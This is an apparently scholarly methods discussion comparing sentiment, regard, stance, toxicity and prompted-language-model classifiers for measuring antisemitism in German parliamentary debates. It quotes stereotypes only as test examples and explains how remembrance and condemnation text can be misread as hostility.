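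The correction depends on the quality of the reference. Haq and Saldías warn that Wikipedia has biases, such as a Western focus, and a model that repeats a biased article gets a gap of zero. They also caution that automatic regard classifiers can miss context. If the reference scores 0.95, a model's answer can score at most 0.05 higher, however hostile it is. The analysis also left out prompts that a model refused to answer, which removed the most controversial ones for Gemma.

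The same idea could work for embeddings. One could train an embedding on history textbooks or encyclopedia articles from the same period and subtract its effect size from that of the embedding trained on parliamentary debates. This suggestion rests on reasoning alone, and it would be harder to do well because the reference texts would have to discuss the atrocity about as often as the debates do. If they discussed it more, the subtraction would remove too much and could hide real hostility in parliament.

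## When is it better to classify what a text says about the group?

Classifying sentences is better when the question is whether writers are hostile to a group. A classifier labels a sentence or speech, for example by whether the speaker is for or against Jews, so it can in principle distinguish mourning from insult. In practice, many classifiers still react to grim or offensive words, and some have the same confound they were meant to avoid. Word lists remain better for describing what a large body of text associates with a group, whatever the writers' attitudes.

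### Regard

Sheng and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise regard, the impression a text gives of a group. They had two early language models complete openings such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for", and selected 360 of the resulting sentences. They replaced each group's name with "XYZ" so that annotators couldn't react to the group itself. Three annotators then labelled every sentence for sentiment and regard.

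The instructions tell annotators to consider whether the sentence reveals something about XYZ's character. "XYZ was fired" usually lowers regard because it suggests XYZ did something wrong, while "XYZ was laid off" usually doesn't. By the same rule, regard for XYZ doesn't change when a neighbour murders XYZ.

People applied these instructions fairly consistently. When they chose between positive, neutral and negative, their agreement was 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When they had three more options, for mixed and nonsensical sentences, agreement was about 0.5 for both.

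Sheng and colleagues don't report how many sentences got different labels for sentiment and regard, but the two sets of human labels correlated at 0.82 overall. Scores from VADER, a popular program that looks up words in a sentiment dictionary, correlated with the human regard labels at only 0.61. A researcher who uses such a program to measure regard therefore has two problems, because sentiment is not the same as regard and the program also makes mistakes in scoring sentiment.

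The team kept 302 sentences with a clear majority label and used 212 of them to train a classifier based on BERT, an early language model from Google. The classifier labelled nearly 80% of the test sentences correctly, over 20 percentage points more than any alternative. But the test set had only 30 sentences, so the classifier's true accuracy could be from about 60% to 90%.

None of the training sentences came from political speeches, and none concerned a religious group. The instructions could also lead to errors on remembrance text, because annotators should assume some truth in what a sentence reports about XYZ. Under this rule, "XYZ was described as a smart person" raises regard, and "Nazi newspapers described the Jews as greedy" would lower regard for Jews, even if the speaker is exposing propaganda.

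Grim events in a text also seem to affect regard classifiers somewhat. Some of Haq and Saldías's Wikipedia texts scored as negative because of their historical content.

### Stance

Stance classifiers predict whether a writer is for or against a named target. Political scientists have measured the errors that occur when researchers use sentiment in place of stance, and found the largest errors on a subject that made both sides angry.

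One of their tests used 7,146 survey answers that mention Donald Trump. The survey asked people what about American politics made them proud, hopeful, angry or worried, so the sentiment label came from the question. The stance label came from whether the same people said elsewhere in the survey that they approved of Trump. The two labels correlated at 0.51 and often disagreed, since someone can be proud of the protests against Trump.

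The researchers trained one set of classifiers on the sentiment labels and another on the stance labels. They scored them with F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged texts that really belong to the category, and recall $R$, the share of the category that the classifier finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A BERT model trained on sentiment labels had an F1 of 0.875 for sentiment but only 0.724 for stance. The same kind of model trained on stance labels reached 0.854 for stance. A better model alone therefore didn't solve the problem, because it also had to be trained on the right labels.

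Another test used tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court in 2018, after a professor accused him of sexual assault. Supporters were angry about the accusation and opponents were angry about the nomination, so sentiment and stance were almost unrelated (correlation 0.03). The BERT model trained on sentiment scored 0.954 for sentiment but did little better than chance at stance, for which the model trained on stance scored 0.938.

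The error also changed the study's conclusions. Conservatives were much more likely than liberals to support Kavanaugh, but this difference disappeared with the sentiment-trained BERT model. It would have looked as if hardly anyone, liberal or conservative, wanted him on the court.

Debates about an atrocity probably resemble the Kavanaugh tweets more than the survey answers, because nearly everyone will use grim words. The same researchers also found that among tweets about the 2017 Women's March, those with negative language were more likely to support the march than to oppose it, often because the writers were upset about what had prompted it.

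### Asking a language model

Researchers can now ask a large language model the question in ordinary language, without training it for the task, but the wording matters a great deal. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, gave three models the same 2,390 tweets about politicians and asked separately for sentiment, emotional valence and stance. All three models matched the human stance labels best when asked for stance. When asked for "sentiment", their answers mostly reflected valence, and Burnham estimates that using those answers to measure opinion would give the right result at most about two-thirds of the time.

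A memorial speech is also difficult because it usually mentions both victims and perpetrators, and the speaker has opposite attitudes to them. The nearest published test uses tweets that mention both Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In *Stay Tuned*, Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025) had two people score tweets from −1 (against the candidate) to 1 (for the candidate), then compared six automatic methods with the average of the two scores.

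GPT-4 Omni, OpenAI's 2024 model, did best without additional training, with a correlation of about 0.78. VADER failed on the tweets that mention both candidates. Its scores correlated at −0.10 with the human scores for Biden, which is indistinguishable from no relation. VADER gives the whole tweet one score, which doesn't show which candidate the angry words are about. GPT-4 Omni also did relatively poorly on these tweets when it was prompted for sentiment without a named target.

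Griswold and colleagues improved the models further by training them on 200 hand-scored tweets per candidate. For GPT-4 Omni, including examples in the prompt or instructing it to reason step by step sometimes worked nearly as well. They also tried training labels that took less work to produce, by assuming that members of Congress support their own party's candidate and oppose the other. This helped some models, but a similar assumption would be risky for texts about remembrance, because party membership is a poor guide to what a particular sentence about Jews expresses.

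These models are old by late-2026 standards, and current ones probably do better. But the texts were easier than parliamentary debates in one respect, because a tweet has at most 280 characters, whereas a speaker may spend several paragraphs describing a prejudice before rejecting it.

### Quoting hatred to condemn it

People who condemn a hateful claim often have to repeat it. Philosophers distinguish between using words, as in writing "Jews are born greedy", and mentioning them, as in writing that this charge "arises from medieval stereotypes".

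Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether models can tell the difference. They took pairs of a hateful statement and a reply written by an expert to refute it. The two texts shared a run of more than three words on average. The table shows how often several systems made each kind of mistake when asked to detect hate speech:

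| System | Replies wrongly called hateful | Hateful statements missed |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24% | 78% |
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 21% | 33% |
| Perspective, "toxicity" score | 20% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 9% | 20% |

The mistakes seem to come partly from confusing use with mention. When the team asked GPT-4 whether each text used or mentioned the harmful words, it misclassified 20% of the replies to hate speech as uses. The team also ran both tests on replies to false claims about vaccines and other subjects. Across both sets of replies, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of those it had misclassified as uses and 5% of those it had correctly recognised as mentions.

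Quotation marks didn't help. Among replies to hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 29% of those with quotation marks and 7% of those without, but the percentages imply that only seven replies had quotation marks. The pattern was the same for replies to false claims, at 25% and 10%. Gligorić and colleagues think people use quotation marks to distance themselves from particularly harsh language, and that the models react to that language.

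Better instructions removed most of the errors. The team explained the difference between use and mention in the prompt, added examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly called hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%. The share of hateful statements it caught fell only from 80% to 78%.

Another method separates the quotation from the text around it. *Hypothesis Engineering for Zero-Shot Hate Speech Detection* (2022) started with a model that decides whether one text implies another, and which had wrongly flagged every test example that condemned hate speech by quoting or referring to it. The new procedure works as follows for the sentence "The claim that 'Jews are greedy' is a disgrace":

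1. Cut out the quotation and put a placeholder in its place, which leaves "The claim that [X] is a disgrace".
2. Ask whether the quotation, "Jews are greedy", is hateful. It is.
3. Ask whether the rest of the sentence implies "This text supports [X]". It doesn't, so the sentence as a whole isn't hate speech.

The procedure shows exactly where a decision came from, which is an advantage over a single yes or no. But it relies on quotation marks, and speakers often paraphrase. In a transcript, the claim reported in "They told us that the Jews were to blame for everything" may have no quotation marks around it.

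### How well do models detect antisemitism?

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on 11,315 English tweets about Jews, Israel and antisemitism. Human annotators had labelled 17% of the tweets as antisemitic, using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition, which is controversial mainly because of its examples about criticism of Israel.

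The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had the best result, an F1 of 0.66. If its precision and recall were equal, it would have missed about a third of the antisemitic tweets, and about a third of the tweets it flagged wouldn't have been antisemitic. Some of the errors may have occurred because the annotators could look at images, links and replies that weren't included in the model's input.

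The team's best prompt took the models through five steps. Patel and colleagues removed one step at a time to see which ones mattered. Three steps helped every model in this comparison: looking for features such as sarcasm, criticism and quotations, asking whether the author promotes antisemitism or raises awareness of it, and asking whether the author's stance towards Jews is favourable. But most models seemed to do slightly better without the step that told them to check the post against the official definition.

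The researchers also read 260 tweets that all eight models misclassified. About a quarter were quotations or news reports, including most of the antisemitic tweets that every model missed. Most of the harmless tweets that every model flagged contained offensive language or stereotypes. The models also flagged a tweet about the baseball player Kiké Hernández because his nickname resembles a slur.

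So a model may wrongly classify a condemnation as hateful because it repeats hateful words, or fail to flag a hostile claim because it looks like news. A prompt that instructs models not to flag mentions could make the second error more common. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can disguise harmful content as a reply to someone else's.

### Toxicity scores

A toxicity score estimates how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. Researchers use such scores to compare what language models write about different groups, and websites use them to moderate comments. Toxicity scores can have the same confound as sentiment scores, because text that defends a group against violence tends to contain the same words as text that threatens the group.

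*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) showed this with 3,728 short test sentences. Many of the harmless ones differ from a hateful sentence by only a few words. The team chose the tests partly based on interviews with staff of organisations that work on online hate. Several of them worried about systems that punish people for objecting to hate. The table gives the share of sentences that each system classified correctly. The two BERT models differ only in their training data.

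| Kind of sentence | Example | Perspective | BERT, first version | BERT, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | "[Group] are scum." | 99% | 91% | 81% |
| Condemnation that quotes an insult | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | 16% | 27% | 33% |
| Condemnation without a quotation | "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting." | 18% | 29% | 30% |
| Rejection of harm | "No [group] deserves to die." | 4% | 13% | 12% |
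| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | 84% | 21% | 59% |

The sentences in the fourth row are the closest to remembrance. Perspective, a widely used service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, classified only about five of these 133 sentences correctly. One of the five was "We shouldn't let [group] suffer", which could easily appear in a memorial speech. The sentences covered seven groups, including Muslims and immigrants but not Jews.

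A fourth system, SiftNinja, correctly labelled 96% of the sentences that reject harm, but only because it labelled almost everything harmless. It caught only 9% of the hateful sentences. Accuracy on harmless text therefore means little unless one also reports the share of hateful text the system catches.

Röttger and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2020, so the exact figures are out of date. In Gligorić and colleagues' later test, the same Perspective score wrongly flagged 21% of replies to hate speech. The texts probably explain part of the difference, because experts wrote those replies as arguments, whereas many HateCheck sentences differed from an insult by a few words.

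Error rates can also differ between groups. In Gligorić and colleagues' data, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 12% of the replies that defended Jews, 5% of those that defended Muslims and 1% of those that defended women. If people defended Jews and women equally often and nobody attacked either group, GPT-4's labels would show about ten times as much "hate" in the text about Jews.

### When more remembrance looks like more hostility

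Even a low error rate can distort a historical trend, because sentences that condemn hatred may greatly outnumber hostile ones. The next table uses GPT-4's error rates from Gligorić and colleagues' test, but the numbers of sentences are invented. Hostility stays the same while condemnation becomes ten times as common:

| Sentences in the debates (invented) | Flagged with the simple prompt | Flagged with the better prompt |
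|---|---|---|
| 200 hostile, 1,000 condemning | 160 + 89 = 249 | 155 + 16 = 171 |
| 200 hostile, 10,000 condemning | 160 + 889 = 1,049 | 155 + 155 = 310 |

With the simple prompt, measured hostility more than quadruples, although actual hostility hasn't increased. Remembrance may have caused the same kind of error in the sentiment score for the German debates. The better prompt reduces the error but doesn't remove it, and half of the 310 flagged sentences still condemn hatred.

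If the error rates are known, one can correct the total. Let $q$ be the share of sentences that the classifier flags, $t$ the share of hostile sentences it catches and $f$ the share of harmless sentences it wrongly flags. The true share of hostile sentences, $\pi$, then follows from the first equation:

$$q=\pi t+(1-\pi)f\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi=\frac{q-f}{t-f}$$

In the second row, the simple prompt flags 1,049 of 10,200 sentences, so $q$ is about 0.103. With $t=0.80$ and $f=0.089$, the formula gives 0.0196, or 200 sentences, which is correct.

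When hostility is rare, small errors in $f$ change the corrected estimate a lot. If a researcher used 0.080 for $f$ instead of 0.089, the estimate would rise from 200 sentences to about 324. The error rates may also change over time, as speakers adopt new words or quote more often. Researchers should therefore label a random sample from every period by hand and calculate the rates for each period, instead of using rates from a test on tweets.

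### Remembrance with a hostile purpose

A topic classifier could find all the speeches about the Holocaust, but it couldn't show what the speakers were using the subject for. *The populist radical right as memory entrepreneur?* examines this in speeches by the far-right AfD in 2017 and 2018. The researchers read the party's speeches and other contributions in parliament and coded 763 passages that refer to the past. Of these, 190 concerned Nazism and the Second World War:

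| How the passage treats German responsibility for Nazi crimes | Passages | Share of the 190 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 37 | 19% |
| Plays the crimes down, for example through comparisons | 98 | 52% |
| Rejects the established way of remembering them | 55 | 29% |

Even the passages that accept responsibility often serve another purpose. In one, a speaker calls the Holocaust a unique crime that gives Germany a special responsibility towards Israel, and then accuses the government of financing hatred of Jews in the Middle East. The study finds that the party used such statements to justify its opposition to Muslim immigration. A classifier that measures attitudes towards Jews might correctly label such a speech as favourable and miss its hostility to Muslims.

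Some passages both support remembrance and reject it. One speaker calls for dignified remembrance of Nazi atrocities and, in the same sentence, attacks a "guilt complex" that he says leaves Germany defenceless. A classifier given only the first half would probably count it as remembrance, so it needs the surrounding text as well as the sentence with the search term.

These figures describe how one party treated Germany's memory of Nazism and don't measure antisemitism. A speaker can compare the European Union to a dictatorship, which the researchers counted as playing down Nazi crimes, without expressing any view of Jews. The researchers checked the coding by having the same person repeat it three months later. The results matched more than 90% of the time, but this check doesn't show whether another person would have made the same decisions.

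A single "antisemitic" label would hide differences between passages from the German debates, so it would make sense to ask separate questions about each passage: what the speaker's attitude to Jews is, whether any hostile words are the speaker's own, what the speaker thinks of remembering the Holocaust, and whether the passage attacks another group.

### Solidarity in German debates

*LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* similarly classifies whether speakers express solidarity with migrants or oppose it, and on what grounds, such as shared belonging, economic contribution or compassion for people in need. An earlier study by members of the same team applied this scheme to women as well as migrants.

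A word association test could score a speech about refugees fleeing murder and hunger as biased against them. The solidarity scheme counts the speech in their favour, and its compassion category records that it presents them as people in need. Researchers can also use the category to detect one-sided portrayal, by checking whether compassion has displaced other reasons for solidarity.

The study found much solidarity with migrants in the postwar debates and a strong shift towards opposition after 2015. It shows that researchers can apply detailed questions about attitudes to German parliamentary speeches from different periods, but it can't settle the dispute about the antisemitism scores because it concerns another group.

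### Choosing a method

Each method needs different preparation and makes different mistakes:

| | Word lists and embeddings | Classifier trained on labelled text | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Word lists and enough text to train an embedding | Usually hundreds or thousands of hand-labelled passages | A prompt, and hand-labelled passages to test it |
| What outsiders can check | Every word and its share of the score | The labels and the error rates | The prompt, the answers and the error rates |
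| Typical mistake with remembrance text | Counts "murder" against the victims | Learns that grim subjects go with hostile labels | Takes quoted hatred for the speaker's own view |

Word lists are the most transparent of the three methods. A language model can generate an explanation for its answer, but the explanation may not reflect how it produced the answer. The provider may also replace the model, so other researchers can't always repeat the analysis.

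The amount of computation depends on how often the model has to answer. Patel and colleagues asked some models about each tweet 30 times and took the majority answer, or almost 340,000 answers per model for a single prompt. Griswold and colleagues tested their trained models on only one split of the data because repeating the training would have taken too many resources. Models can also fail to give a usable answer, as the smaller of two Gemma models did for 15% of the posts in Patel and colleagues' main comparison.

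Classifying every use of a rare name can take little work. *Jude* appears fewer than 6 times per 100,000 words in every period of the German corpus. The Bundestag part has about 229 million words, so it contains fewer than 14,000 uses of *Jude*, not many more than the number of tweets Patel and colleagues classified. A language model could now classify each use from its surrounding paragraph, which would answer Walter and colleagues' question better than another WEAT score.

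Word lists are better for finding patterns that no single sentence reveals. In the earlier example of a newspaper that used "Jewish" mostly in articles about antisemitism, a stance classifier might find no hostility in any article, but an embedding would still show the one-sided pattern. Word lists also suit a first search through a very large body of text, when researchers don't yet know which groups or periods to study closely.

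The two methods also work well together. A researcher could use the word lists to find periods when a group's name moved closer to "murder" or "greedy", then classify the passages that use the name near those words. The shift is poor evidence of hostility if most of the passages mourn or condemn wrongs done to the group, but it does reflect hostility if the speakers are accusing the group themselves.
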